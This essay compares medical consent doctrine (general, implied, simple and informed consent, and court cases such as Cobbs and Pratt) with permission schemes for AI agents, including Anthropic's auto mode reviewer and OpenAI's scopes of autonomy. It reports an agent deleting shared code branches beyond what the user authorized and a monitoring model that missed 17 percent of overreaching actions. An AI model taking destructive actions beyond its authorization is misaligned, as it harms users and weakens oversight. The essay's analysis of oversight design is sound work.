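# Implied and general consent in routine medical care as a model for approving large numbers of AI agent actions

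## How hospitals cover routine steps without asking each time

Consent in medicine is a patient's agreement to an examination, test or treatment. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914, reproduced by LSU Law), the court held that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to their own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Hospitals rarely ask before each routine step, although a strict application of that right would seem to require it. Staff take blood, set up drips and take patients for X-rays based on a form the patient signed on arrival and on what the patient does at the time, such as holding out an arm.

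Designers of AI agents face a similar difficulty. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a user, and one task can take thousands of small steps, far more than a person can sensibly approve one by one. Whether the hospital's arrangement would also suit agents depends first on what patients agree to, and when.

### From the admission desk to the operating room

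A patient at an American hospital can give general consent by signing a form that explicitly agrees to a whole class of routine acts. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), a hospital system, requires this signature at every admission, and counts three hours in the emergency department as an admission. Under UTMB's *Consent* policy, last amended in December 2024, the agreement lasts for the whole hospital stay unless the patient revokes it, which she can do verbally. At UTMB's clinics, one signature lasts a year and covers every UTMB provider.

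Then a nurse comes to take blood, and the woman holds out her arm. This is implied consent, real agreement shown by conduct instead of words. Marco, Derse and Kaczander (2005), in *Informed Consent for Emergency Procedures*, count blood draws and drips among the procedures that emergency departments consider routine and carry out after general consent, spoken or written. The form she signed covers blood draws as a class, and by holding out her arm she shows that she is willing to have this one now.

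In practice, the second agreement can be weak. For *Patient perceptions of in‐hospital laboratory blood testing* (2023), Pokharel, Khawaja and colleagues interviewed 16 people in Alberta and British Columbia, mostly recent patients, with a few relatives and caregivers. Staff had not explicitly asked any of them for consent before drawing blood. Most had heard what was about to happen, assumed it was part of their care and held out an arm. One bedridden patient recalled that staff "basically just took my arm out and they did it". That looks less like agreement than nondissent, where staff go ahead because a person who could have objected did not. The case shows how little difference there is between a patient offering an arm and a nurse taking it, but the study cannot establish how common such cases are, because it had only 16 participants and some may have volunteered because blood tests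 had bothered them.

In *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, accepts non-verbal consent for some quick steps that are minimally invasive or non-invasive, particularly examinations. Even then, it expects doctors to explain what they are going to do and why, make clear that the patient can say no, stop at once if the patient does, and watch for signs of confusion or unhappiness.

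Next, the radiographer explains what the X-ray is for and how to lie, and the woman lies down. Whitney, McGuire and McCullough (2004), in *A Typology of Shared Decision Making, Informed Consent, and Simple Consent*, would call this simple consent, meaning agreement to a low-risk act after a brief explanation, without a full account of risks and alternatives. They hold that every medical intervention needs some type of consent, but that patients can show consent to low-risk ones indirectly, for instance by filling a prescription. Simple consent and implied consent can describe the same moment, because "simple" refers to how much the staff explain and "implied" to how the patient shows that she agrees.

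*Implied Consent*, a training text for US Army medical staff, notes that staff who infer consent from a patient's conduct cannot know what she actually knows. It treats a patient who sits outside the X-ray room in a hospital gown with an X-ray slip as having agreed, but she may not realize, for example, that the radiographer will have to press on her bones. The text also infers consent when a radiographer announces that a needle is about to go into the patient's kneecap. That seems too generous, because waiting outside an X-ray room suggests that a patient came for a picture but is poor evidence that she came for a needle. By contrast, *Informed Consent or Refusal to Consent to Care*, a sample hospital policy by the American health lawyer Kim Stanger that cites Idaho law, lets the general form cover routine laboratory tests, drugs and radiology but asks for a separate written consent before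 invasive imaging.

Putting in a drip is routine, and general consent plus the patient's cooperation is normally enough. If a nurse later wants to give donated blood through the same line, Stanger's sample policy requires specific written consent, unless the consent for an operation already covers it. The patient would feel little difference between a bag of fluid and a bag of blood, so staff could not tell from her conduct alone whether she accepts the blood. Doctors also disagree about which procedures are routine. Marco and colleagues report that emergency physicians vary widely in whether they seek written consent, spoken consent or none for procedures ranging from drawing blood to lumbar puncture. They also note that the United States has no national standard for which procedures need written consent.

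By late afternoon the surgeon wants to operate, and the woman's earlier consent does not cover surgery. She now has to give specific consent, which is agreement to one named act before anyone does it. Because surgery carries serious risk, her consent also has to be informed, meaning that she gives it after someone has explained the risks, benefits and alternatives. Her doctor should also cover the likelihood of success and what may happen if she declines. UTMB requires a signed disclosure form for any procedure on a state panel's list and for any procedure under general, spinal, epidural or regional anesthesia. Marco and colleagues and Whitney and colleagues agree that the signature does not replace the conversation.

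Whitney and colleagues distinguish simple from informed consent by risk, regardless of how many options the patient has. Their example is a man with a gunshot wound to the abdomen. He has no realistic alternative to surgery, but if time allows, his doctors should still tell him about bleeding, infection and the possible loss of his spleen, and he may refuse. However, their working definition of a high-risk intervention is one for which the physician seeks informed consent. This is circular, because it describes what doctors already do and gives a hospital no independent test for deciding which kind of consent a new procedure needs.

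Informed consent also needs renewing sooner than the admission form. If the woman's condition changes before surgery in a way that raises the risk, UTMB requires a new discussion and a new form, except in an emergency. Stanger's sample policy adds the passage of time as a reason to ask again, with 30 days as an example.

### Emergencies and the fiction of consent

The examples so far involved a patient who was awake. If the same woman had arrived unconscious after a car crash, surgeons could have operated to save her life without her agreement. Many writers still classify this as implied consent. The Army text does, and so does a health-law text at LSU Law, on the reasoning that a reasonable person would want emergency care.

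Australian Emergency Law (2021), a legal blog, argues that it is a mistake to treat unconscious patients as having given implied consent. It takes its example of implied consent from an old American case about a vaccination queue, where a person who watches others roll up their sleeves for the injection and then rolls up her own has agreed to it. An unconscious person has done nothing from which anyone could infer agreement. The blog follows Lord Goff, an English judge, who justified such treatment by necessity in *In re F* (1990). He required that it be impracticable to communicate with the patient and that the treatment be what a reasonable person would do in the patient's best interests. A Canadian judge had reached a similar conclusion in *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), relying on the surgeon's duty to save life. Siebrasse (1989), in *Malette v. Shulman*, quotes him as preferring to set consent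 aside "instead of resorting to a fiction".

The blog concedes that the label probably matters little when a paramedic treats an unconscious stranger, but it matters a great deal to anyone applying implied consent elsewhere. A patient who consents by conduct can also withdraw consent by conduct, and her consent covers only what she understands. The emergency rule requires no act from her, but it is narrow. Lord Goff would not let it override a patient's known wishes, and he thought that treating a person of sound mind under the rule would ordinarily require an emergency, since otherwise someone could ask her. A hospital therefore cannot plead necessity for a routine blood draw from a conscious patient who can be asked.

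Doctors can be liable for overriding a patient's known wishes, even in an emergency. In a case that Siebrasse discusses, a doctor gave blood to a badly injured Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing transfusions. The trial judge ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery, although he had probably saved her life. Siebrasse thinks the result is absurd, and the damages are hard to defend if the alternative was death. But the court plainly did not let doctors assume consent whenever treatment would help. It makes sense to use the term "implied consent" only for agreement that a person actually gives, and "presumed consent" for emergencies.

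### What the signature covers

General consent covers much of the care given in an ordinary hospital day. Henry Ford Health's *General Consent*, for example, is a two-page form that this Michigan hospital group uses for both inpatients and outpatients. The patient agrees to receive "medical care, tests, procedures, drugs and other therapies that may be ordered", and to give samples of blood, urine, other body fluids or tissue when needed. She also acknowledges that staff will explain her treatment plan, that she can ask questions and refuse care at any time, that supervised students may take part, and that she might have to sign a different form for some kinds of procedure.

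This treatment clause does not specify any tests or drugs, or how often staff will draw blood. It also omits the risks of a needle or an X-ray, the alternatives, and any list of the procedures that require the different form. A patient who read it all would still not know what was going to happen to her that afternoon, but she would know that she could ask about it and stop it.

The form is much more exact on other matters. If a staff member or first responder comes into contact with her blood, the hospital may run an HIV test without further consent, though it will give her information first. Staff may take pictures and video and use them for education. The hospital accepts no responsibility for valuables she keeps with her. If she uses illegal drugs, alcohol or tobacco on the premises, the hospital may assume she is discharging herself against medical advice. In some billing disputes, it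 may sue on her behalf to recover its charges. One signature covers all of this along with the blood draws, and the form offers no way to accept one part and decline another.

Stanger, a lawyer, thinks generic consent forms are probably sufficient in practice for basic care. But in *Consent Forms v. Informed Consent*, he says they are not informed consent if nobody has explained the material risks and benefits, and that relying on them is dangerous as care becomes riskier.

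Somebody therefore has to decide which acts a signature or an outstretched arm covers. UTMB does so mainly by risk. Under UTMB's *Implied Consent Policy Term Definition*, staff may rely on implied consent for routine care that does not involve significant risk, and they rarely document it. A procedure that poses more than a slight risk of bodily harm needs the signed disclosure form. UTMB counts a risk as more than slight if knowing about it would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept the treatment. This test is better than the circular one because it depends on the patient's decision rather than the doctor's habits.

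Even a procedure with little bodily risk may need explicit consent because of what it reveals about the patient or how intimate it is. UTMB bars staff from relying on implied consent for HIV tests, apart from exceptions in a separate policy, even though the blood draw is the same as for a potassium test. *Blood-borne virus testing in European emergency departments* reports that British hospitals are now moving away from this special status for HIV tests. UTMB also requires written consent before anyone performs a breast, pelvic, prostate or rectal examination for teaching purposes on a patient under anesthesia, where physical danger can hardly be the main worry.

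The policy is also not entirely consistent. It opens by requiring informed consent, with a discussion of risks and alternatives, before any care, treatment or services. An annual clinic form or a patient holding out an arm plainly doesn't meet that requirement.

In Switzerland, "general consent" commonly means permission for researchers to use a patient's health data and biological samples in future projects. The country's Human Research Act, in force since 2014, permits this under certain conditions, according to *General consent*, a page from the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences (SAMS). This is easy to confuse with general consent to treatment because Swiss patients also receive the research form at registration, often with the admission papers. Fuchs, in *The Value of Consent*, reports that about 75 percent of patients at one Zurich hospital sign it. The University Hospital Zurich tells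 its patients that refusing does not affect their treatment, whereas a patient who refused the Henry Ford form would be declining the care itself.

### AI agents and permission prompts

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers connect it to software tools such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. The user types a task. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next request. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or someone stops it. Each use of a tool, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, is one agent action.

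At a permission prompt, the program shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for a yes or no. In hospital terms, a yes is specific consent, because it covers one named act that has not happened yet. Whether that consent is also informed depends on how well the user understands the command on the screen, and many users could not have written that command themselves.

An agent's actions add up quickly because it works in small steps and often cannot choose the next one until it has seen the result of the last. Suppose a user asks an agent to replace an outdated component in a program of 60 files. If the agent reads, edits and tests each file, it takes 180 actions. If a third of the edits fail at first and the agent has to repeat all three steps for those files, the total rises to 240. If every action required approval and each prompt took ten seconds to answer, the user would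 spend 40 minutes answering and might well stop reading the prompts long before the end, a problem known as approval fatigue. A company running ten agents, each on a program like this one, would face 2,400 prompts.

Most of those actions would matter about as much as a blood pressure reading. But the same run could also delete a folder or message a customer, and the request to approve that might be prompt number 163, between two requests to read a file. Hospitals, by contrast, have a separate conversation with the patient and use a separate form before they operate.

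A user can give an agent broad permission at the start of a task, or show it by letting the agent carry on. People disagree about whether this permission can legitimately cover actions the user never considers individually. Defenders think it can for routine actions, because someone who understands what kind of thing the agent will do, and can stop it, has also agreed to each instance. Sceptics reply that agreeing to such a vague description authorizes much less than the people relying on it suppose. Others think a routine blood draw is acceptable because nurses follow professional rules about when and how to do it, not because the patient consented. Still others would let the person giving permission choose in advance which actions require asking first.

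## The view that one broad permission can cover routine acts

When a patient agrees to "a blood draw", many slightly different acts would fit that description, and the nurse chooses the vein, needle and time. Even specific consent therefore leaves some details open, and it is still generally accepted as valid. If people could consent only to acts they had pictured in full, no patient could consent to surgery, because patients don't know where each stitch will go.

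Defenders of broad permission argue that one general consent can cover repeated routine acts. A patient who agrees at admission to routine blood draws knows roughly what each one will involve, and she probably doesn't care how the third differs from the first. If her reasons for accepting one also apply to the next, asking again gives her nothing new to decide. This argument does not extend to a form covering any treatment the doctor thinks best, because those treatments could have as little in common as a blood draw and an amputation. Courts have refused to treat such blanket forms as real consent.

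Defenders can also appeal to the patient's authority over her own care. Someone who tells the nurse to take whatever blood the doctors need, and not to wake her to discuss it, has made a decision. A hospital that kept asking would override that decision, even if it meant to respect her. This is probably the best argument for the view, but it applies only to people who made such a choice. A patient who signed at the admission desk because everyone signs may never have considered whether she wanted to be asked.

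Either way, somebody has to work out which acts are minor enough, and similar enough, to share one permission.

### Sorting decisions by risk and certainty

Whitney and colleagues separate simple from informed consent by risk and add a second axis, certainty. A decision is certain when only one option makes medical sense, and uncertain when two or more do. Both axes are continuous, but combining their extremes gives four types of decision.

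| | One reasonable option | Two or more reasonable options |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Surgery for a gunshot wound: informed consent | Treatment of early breast cancer: informed consent and a shared decision |
| **Low risk** | A smaller dose of a diuretic after a low potassium result: simple consent | Treatment of raised cholesterol: simple consent and a shared decision |

A riskier medical decision requires more explanation from the doctor and more explicit agreement from the patient, but the two have something to choose together only when no option is clearly best. A woman with a small, localized breast cancer can have the breast removed, or have only the lump removed and then radiation, and the cure rates are the same. Some women want the whole breast removed so that they can stop worrying about recurrence, while others care more about their body image, or about travel and time off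 work. A man with raised cholesterol can also choose between changing only his habits and taking a drug as well, though much less depends on his decision.

The potassium case involves neither serious risk nor a real choice. Whitney and colleagues think it is enough for someone on the doctor's staff to tell the patient that his potassium is low, so his dose is going down. Similarly, they say that fully discussing the risks and benefits of a steroid cream for a rash from a nickel ring would be "a waste of time". They also believe that most patients would gladly skip an office visit about a potassium dose. That is plausible, but they support it with another writer's general observation that most patients want doctors to make many of the decisions.

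Whitney and colleagues keep some form of consent in all four corners, so their position falls short of what defenders of broad permission need. The man with low potassium hears about the change and can question or decline it. They have shown that a short explanation is enough for one minor act, but a defender of general consent has to show that one explanation is enough for a hundred such acts. That extra step is reasonable if staff would say the same thing every time, as with daily blood draws. It is harder to justify for dose changes, because each has its own reason.

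### From informed consent to nondissent

A model designed for family doctors comes closer to covering repeated acts. *The Consent Continuum* (Tunzi, Satin and Day, 2021) places medical interventions on a range from informed consent through assent to nondissent. In *Beyond "Just Sign Here"*, an essay for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, they complain that doctors treat consent as all or nothing. Hospital procedures get a formal consent process, while most drug treatment gets none, although it often carries more risk.

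On this view, doctors seek informed consent only for interventions that are high-risk, invasive and out of the ordinary, such as operations under general or spinal anesthesia and drugs with serious side effects. The doctor describes every appropriate option, including doing nothing, and the patient explains them back in her own words and signs.

Assent is for routine interventions of low to medium risk, such as a simple procedure under local anesthetic, a drug with moderate side effects, or an examination of a sensitive part of the body. The doctor briefly explains the condition, lists the options, recommends one and says why. The patient must then actively express agreement.

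Under nondissent, staff tell the patient what they are going to do and why, and that they will go ahead unless she objects. Tunzi, Satin and Day think the great majority of primary care interventions require no more than this. Their hospital examples are daily blood draws, drips, and routine laboratory tests and X-rays, which are largely the acts that admission forms cover. Their version of nondissent requires more than what a bedridden patient described to Pokharel and colleagues, which was that staff simply took the patient's arm. A patient has to know that something is about to happen before her silence can count as permission.

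The essay does not settle whether staff must give this notice before every blood draw or can give it once for the whole stay. A defender of broad permission needs one notice to be enough. That seems fair for a patient who is told on Monday that someone will take blood each morning, and who is awake and able to refuse on Thursday.

Tunzi, Satin and Day at first expected the nature of an intervention to determine its place on the range. But when they tested case scenarios with clinicians, the clinicians imagined different circumstances and placed the same intervention differently. A 60-year-old gynecologist might think nondissent is appropriate for a routine pelvic examination of a woman her own age whom she has treated for 30 years. A 35-year-old family doctor meeting a 21-year-old patient for the first time might want assent or informed consent for the same examination.

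This finding is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's proposals, that clinics post a list of their most common interventions with the type of consent each one needs. If the right type depends on the people involved, the list can only be a starting point. The scenarios also recorded clinicians' judgments. The older patient might be quite comfortable with nondissent after 30 years, but she would know that better than her doctor.

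### What two courts accepted

The vaccination queue that lawyers use to illustrate implied consent comes from *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.* (1891), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. Mary O'Brien was sailing from Queenstown, Ireland, to Boston. Emigrants arriving there without a certificate from the ship's doctor that they were protected against smallpox faced quarantine or vaccination by the port physician. Notices around the ship explained this in various languages and offered vaccination on board.

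About 200 women gathered below deck. O'Brien understood from talking to them that they were there to be vaccinated. From about 15 feet away, she watched the surgeon check each woman's arm and vaccinate those who had no mark. When her turn came, he found no mark and said she should be vaccinated. She told him she had already been vaccinated and that it had left no mark. He said he would vaccinate her again, and she held up her arm. She did not tell him to stop, and she later used the vaccination certificate to get through quarantine.

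O'Brien sued the shipping company for assault and lost. The judges held that the surgeon could go only by "her overt acts and the manifestations of her feelings", whatever she privately felt. The ruling supports the part of the view that relies on conduct, since a nurse who sees an outstretched arm does not have to guess whether the patient is secretly reluctant. O'Brien could also learn from the notices and the queue much of what an explanation would have told her, although nobody sat down with her.

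But if O'Brien consented at all, she consented to a single act that she had just watched the surgeon perform on other women. The case therefore doesn't directly support consent to a long series of future acts. It isn't a very clear example of implied consent either, because her remark about the earlier vaccination sounds like a mild objection, and the alternative to vaccination was detention at the port.

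In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the Supreme Court of California ruled on how much a doctor has to explain to a patient. A surgeon had told Ralph Cobbs what an ulcer operation involved but none of its risks. The operation injured his spleen, and he needed further surgery. This injury happens in about 5 percent of such operations. The court held that before a complicated procedure a doctor must disclose any known risk of death or serious harm, and that, more generally, the patient should hear whatever is material to the decision.

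The court made an exception for the relatively minor risks of common procedures, which doctors need not discuss when everyone knows they are very rare. A footnote lists the risks of taking a blood sample, including abscess, blood poisoning, a clot in the lung and death. A nurse who read out that list before every blood draw would alarm patients without helping them decide. The doctor still has to check whether a common procedure is unsafe for this particular patient, for instance by asking about bad reactions to a drug. The remark about blood samples did not decide the case, which was about stomach surgery, but it gives good legal support for keeping routine explanations short.

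The exception in *Cobbs* depends on common knowledge. Nearly every adult has had blood taken and knows what it is like, but many people who use AI agents have little idea what the commands on the screen could do. A developer who wanted to rely on *Cobbs* would therefore have to explain more than a nurse does, at least until agents are as familiar as blood tests.

The court also limited what a permission covers. A doctor who has consent for one treatment and performs a substantially different one commits battery, and the patient does not have to show that the doctor was careless. In one of the court's examples, a patient agreed to a hernia operation, and the doctor also removed both her ovaries. Her consent did not cover the removal, even though both procedures were abdominal surgery under the same anesthetic.

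### One form for eight intensive-care procedures

Nicole Davis and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested whether one early agreement could replace several later ones in a 16-bed intensive care unit, as UChicago Medicine described in *Early use of universal forms boosts informed consent among ICU patients* (2003). In the last two months of 2001, patients, or relatives deciding for them, had a chance to accept or refuse 155 of 292 invasive procedures, or 53 percent. The researchers attributed the missed chances to the urgency of the procedures and the difficulty of finding a relative in time.

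The researchers then wrote a single form explaining the risks and benefits of the eight most common procedures. It covered placing four kinds of catheter, lumbar puncture, draining fluid from the chest, draining it from the abdomen, and inserting a breathing tube. Staff presented the form soon after each patient arrived. In March and April 2002 they had consent in advance for 308 of 340 procedures, just over 90 percent. The share of decisions that patients made for themselves rose from 28.4 to 34.4 percent. Patients and relatives understood the procedures well in both periods, and the researchers found no difference in understanding between the two periods.

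The rise is too large to dismiss, although the study compared one unit with itself a few months earlier and had no control group. Staff also knew about the new process and may have tried harder because of it. Asking early gave patients more say, which is the important result for the view that broad permission can be legitimate. Under the usual practice, staff waited until the need arose and by then often could not ask anyone.

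Still, this form was quite unlike the two pages that a patient signs at Henry Ford Health. It named eight procedures, several of them dangerous, and explained the risks of each. It was closer to eight informed consents in one sitting than to general consent. The study supports collecting decisions together when staff can predict them, but it does not show that people can agree to acts nobody has named.

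Even so, *Universal consent forms raise questions of ethics* (2003) reported concern among observers that the form might violate the spirit of informed consent. One critic, in *Critical Care Plus*, would keep the early conversation and use the list as a checklist, but would not take a signature at that stage. She thought the researchers were using paperwork to address a problem about emergencies. Her suggestion would prevent an early signature from replacing a later discussion, but staff would still have no agreement to rely on in an emergency.

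*Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Alert on Informed Consent Documentation* reports that later research found that bundled forms improved record-keeping in adult intensive care and that families and nurses were more satisfied with care. One children's unit used the forms to end its practice of citing an emergency to perform invasive procedures without a guardian's consent. These results are encouraging, but satisfaction and complete records are weaker evidence of consent than comprehension, which Davis and colleagues measured.

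### Broad permission for AI agents

Anthropic, an AI developer, sorts agent actions in a comparable way. By default its programming agent, Claude Code, shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026 the company described an alternative in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, with three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a prompt, and so do actions that the user has allowed through a standing rule.
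- Edits to files inside the user's project also run without a prompt, because version control, a record of every change, lets the user review them afterwards.
- Everything else goes to automated review by a second model. This includes commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The first two tiers fit the argument for broad permission well. A user who asks for a change to her program can hardly object to the agent reading the program, and she can inspect and reverse an edit. The third tier is different because nobody asks the user to approve each action. The reviewing model judges whether her earlier messages already authorized it, much as a colleague might read a patient's notes to decide whether she had agreed to a procedure. If the model refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and the question goes to the user.

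Anthropic also sets aside some permissions that users have explicitly given. Many people allow every shell command in advance to avoid prompts, and a shell command can do anything from listing files to erasing them. When a user switches to auto mode, the software drops rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run code-formatting tools. Defenders of general consent need this distinction between acts that are alike in what matters to the user, such as runs of a formatting tool, and acts that may share only the way the agent issues them, such as shell commands.

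OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that explicitly confirming every step is often impractical. It instead requires a scope of autonomy that user and agent both understand, somewhat like a contract. The scope defines which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or gain access to, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI wants the scope narrow enough to prevent surprises but not so narrow that users approve everything out of habit.

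In one example, an agent arranging a business trip to London proposes a plan before booking anything: flights on certain dates, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, airport transfers, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The user approves the plan once, and that approval covers every search and booking within those limits.

This is a better general consent than most hospitals obtain. The user knows its purpose, the most it can cost and when it ends. OpenAI requires every scope to have a time limit, while a signature at a UTMB clinic lasts a year. OpenAI is also stricter about acts outside the permission. Surgeons can operate on an unconscious patient without her consent, but an OpenAI model must ask for a wider scope before going beyond its current one, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest.

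These statements describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that the models do not yet fully behave this way. In the later *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it still expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

### An overnight run of 2,000 actions

Suppose a woman who organizes a yearly conference leaves an agent working overnight. She has connected her mailbox and the conference's shared folder. She asks the agent to sort last year's mail, update the shared documents, send speakers their session times and clear out whatever is no longer needed. The job takes 2,000 actions, which a defender of broad permission could sort like this:

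| Actions | Number | Consent | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and reading mail and documents | 1,310 | Implied | Connects the mailbox and folder and sets the task |
| Labeling and archiving mail, editing shared documents | 640 | General | Agrees once, before the run, to a written description of these changes |
| Sending speakers their session times | 47 | Simple | Reads the message and the list of recipients, then approves them together |
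| Deleting an old shared folder for good, sending guests' medical needs to a caterer, making the budget public | 3 | Informed | Decides on each one after reading its risks and alternatives |

A user who asks an agent to sort her mail implicitly consents to its reading the mail, because sorting requires reading. Connecting her mailbox is roughly like a patient holding out an arm. Her consent covers only what she connected, so if the agent came across a password to a colleague's account, using it would be overreach.

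The 640 changes need her explicit consent because she might not expect them. Someone who asks an agent to "update" her documents could be surprised to find a new schedule in front of 30 colleagues the next morning. She can agree to all the changes at once if the folder keeps earlier versions, because they are similar and she can undo them. Otherwise, the edits belong with the actions she approves separately.

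The 47 messages to speakers do not belong with the edits because she cannot take back an email. But the stakes are low, and a second message would correct a wrong time. Only the name and the time vary, so one short explanation covers all of them. The agent can draft the messages while she is still awake, and she can look over the list before she goes to bed.

The three remaining actions could do lasting harm. Deleting the folder might destroy a colleague's only copy of something. The list for the caterer reveals who has which illness, and once the budget is public, anyone can copy it. She should also hear about the alternatives, such as archiving the folder or sending the caterer meal counts without names. The agent has to hold these three actions until morning, which seems a minor delay.

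After setting the task, she makes five decisions. Approving all 2,000 actions individually, at ten seconds each, would take her more than five and a half hours.

The agent can also reduce the number of serious questions by choosing actions that are easier to reverse. In one OpenAI example, a user asks for help unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the agent to show a list before unsubscribing and to suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. General consent can comfortably cover archiving because a mistake is easy to undo. Surgeons seldom have a reversible alternative to an operation such as removing a spleen.

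### Where the sorting is hard

If the agent asked the woman only about risky actions, it would make some choices that she ought to make herself. Suppose two drafts of the conference program put different people first. Choosing between them is hardly dangerous, but only she knows which she prefers, and the agent would pick one without telling her. Whitney and colleagues would treat this choice like the cholesterol decision, which is low in risk but has more than one reasonable option.

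People also disagree about what counts as high risk, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge for patients and doctors. The organizer might not care about the old folder but be mortified if the main speaker received the wrong time. The table ranks the 47 messages below the deletion because most people would, which is weak grounds for saying she agreed to that ranking.

The contents of a message can matter more than the type of action. One of the 1,310 items might be a note from a speaker who is withdrawing because of a cancer diagnosis and has told nobody else. The agent opens it the same way it opens a newsletter. At UTMB, HIV tests need explicit consent even though the blood is drawn the same way as for other tests. UTMB staff know which test they are ordering before they draw the blood, but the agent learns what the note says only by reading it. Implied consent to reading therefore needs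 a separate limit on what the agent may do with what it finds, and even with that limit, the speaker has not agreed to anything.

The kind of permission an act needs can also change with familiarity. After 20 successful runs, the organizer may be happy for the agent to send the session times unless she objects, much as a patient of 30 years may not need a formal conversation with her gynecologist. Allowing this on the first run would be rash. It is hard to say when the change should happen, and the gynecologist in Tunzi, Satin and Day's example is at least the same person at every visit, whereas a software company can replace the model behind an agent between runs.

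The greatest difficulty is probably loose wording. "Clear out whatever is no longer needed" could mean archiving some newsletters or erasing a shared folder. Anthropic describes a real case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic instructs its reviewing model to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so the model should block a deletion like this one.

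Anthropic tested the reviewing model on a small sample of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, and the model let 17 percent of them through. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

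## The view that a broad permission authorizes too little

Surgeons have long made the same mistake as the reviewing model, treating a patient's agreement to one thing as agreement to another. Sceptics about broad permission think it invites this mistake, because the person relying on the consent gets to decide what it meant.

Proponents of this view argue that cutting into someone or reading her letters normally wrongs her, and that her consent changes this because the decision is hers to make and she has made it. If a patient signs a form as broad as Henry Ford Health's without ever thinking about a particular procedure, they argue, she has made no decision about that procedure. A doctor made it, and the hospital is using her signature to pass it off as hers.

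The sceptic can accept that a patient leaves details such as the choice of vein to the nurse, but removing an organ is not a detail of anything on the form. The hospital also wrote the form and benefits from a broad reading of it, while the patient usually cannot change the wording. It therefore seems unfair to settle every doubt about the form's meaning in the hospital's favor.

Millum and Bromwich argue in *Informed Consent* that, for her consent to be valid, a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. They reject the common view that she must also understand everything the other side has a duty to tell her. In one study they cite, 29 percent of patients in American cancer trials wrongly agreed that researchers had already proven the treatment to be the best for their type of cancer. Millum and Bromwich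 think people can sometimes give valid consent despite mistakes like this.

Even so, a broad consent form has trouble meeting Millum and Bromwich's standard, because it leaves vague what the patient is consenting to. A defender could answer that she understands she is consenting to whatever her doctors think best. But Millum and Bromwich also require honesty from the person asking. In their example, a researcher knows that a drug has three risks and tells a volunteer about only two. His consent is invalid, although it would have been valid if the researcher had known of only those two. He understands the same facts in both cases, so his consent must be invalid because the researcher withheld the third risk. A hospital that already has a particular act in mind, but has the patient sign a vague form instead of telling her about it, is in much the same position.

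### Two operations that nobody mentioned

In *Pratt v. Davis* (1906), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $3,000 award against Dr. Pratt, a Chicago physician. Parmelia Davis, who was about 40 and had epilepsy, came to his sanitarium in May 1896. Pratt told her that he needed to repair a tear in her womb, and she agreed. After several weeks she went home no better. In July her husband sent her back for what Pratt called "the finishing work", and Pratt removed her womb and ovaries. He admitted that before the first operation he had told her just enough to get her to agree, "deliberately and calmly deceiving the woman".

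Pratt argued that a patient who puts herself in a surgeon's care without setting limits consents in law to any operation he thinks necessary. The court that heard his first appeal rejected this. It accepted that circumstances can sometimes show consent to a serious operation, but held that engaging a doctor for examination and treatment is not enough on its own. The state's supreme court upheld the award without deciding whether Pratt's argument was good law, so the sceptic's best reasoning comes from the lower court.

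The supreme court's reasoning about the husband's consent is more useful. Pratt claimed that the husband, Mr. Davis, had permitted him to do whatever he saw fit. Mr. Davis denied it, but the judges thought that even on Pratt's account the permission ended when he finished the first operation and the patient went home. A broad permission can therefore end with the occasion it was given for, even if nobody sets an end date. The same judges said that a surgeon who finds something unexpected during an agreed operation must often use his own discretion without consulting anyone, but they would not allow him that freedom two months later.

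Unlike Davis, the patient in *Rogers v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty Company* (1960), a Louisiana Court of Appeal case, had signed a consent form. Dolly Rogers went into a hospital in Shreveport in March 1958 to have her appendix out. The printed form she signed on admission authorized treatment and anesthetics "as found necessary to perform this operation which is advisable", but it had no space to name the operation. Her surgeon, Keith Mason, removed her appendix and also her womb, ovaries and fallopian tubes.

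The court called the form "so ambiguous as to be almost completely worthless" and awarded Rogers $3,500. Nobody accused Mason of carelessness, and the judges had no doubt that he acted in good faith. But he testified that there was no emergency and that he removed the organs as a precaution. The judges also had unusually clear evidence of what Rogers would have said. She had been trying for years to have a child with her second husband, which was the main reason she had been seeing Mason and his partner. Nobody consulted her husband, who was in the hospital one floor below throughout the operation.

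Hospitals can easily correct a form that omits the name of the operation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal agency, sets conditions that American hospitals must meet. Its *Revisions and clarifications to Hospital Interpretive Guidelines for Informed Consent* (2024) includes the name of the specific procedure among the minimum contents of an informed consent form. *Blanket Consent Forms* (1993), on the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, warns doctors that a blanket form is worthless as the only record of consent, though it may protect them from a claim of battery. Mason's form did not protect him even from such a claim.

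A defender of broad permission can accept both rulings while conceding little, because they concern major surgery, which no careful defender would treat like a blood draw. To challenge this position, the sceptic needs cases in which the signed consent did not cover a physically minor act.

### Examinations for teaching

A pelvic examination carries little physical risk. Medical students have traditionally practiced it on women who were under anesthesia for surgery, partly because relaxed muscles make the examination easier to learn. A hospital might try to justify this by citing its admission form. On Henry Ford Health's form, for instance, the patient acknowledges that supervised students may take part in her care, and a student who examines her while a surgeon watches could be said to be taking part in it.

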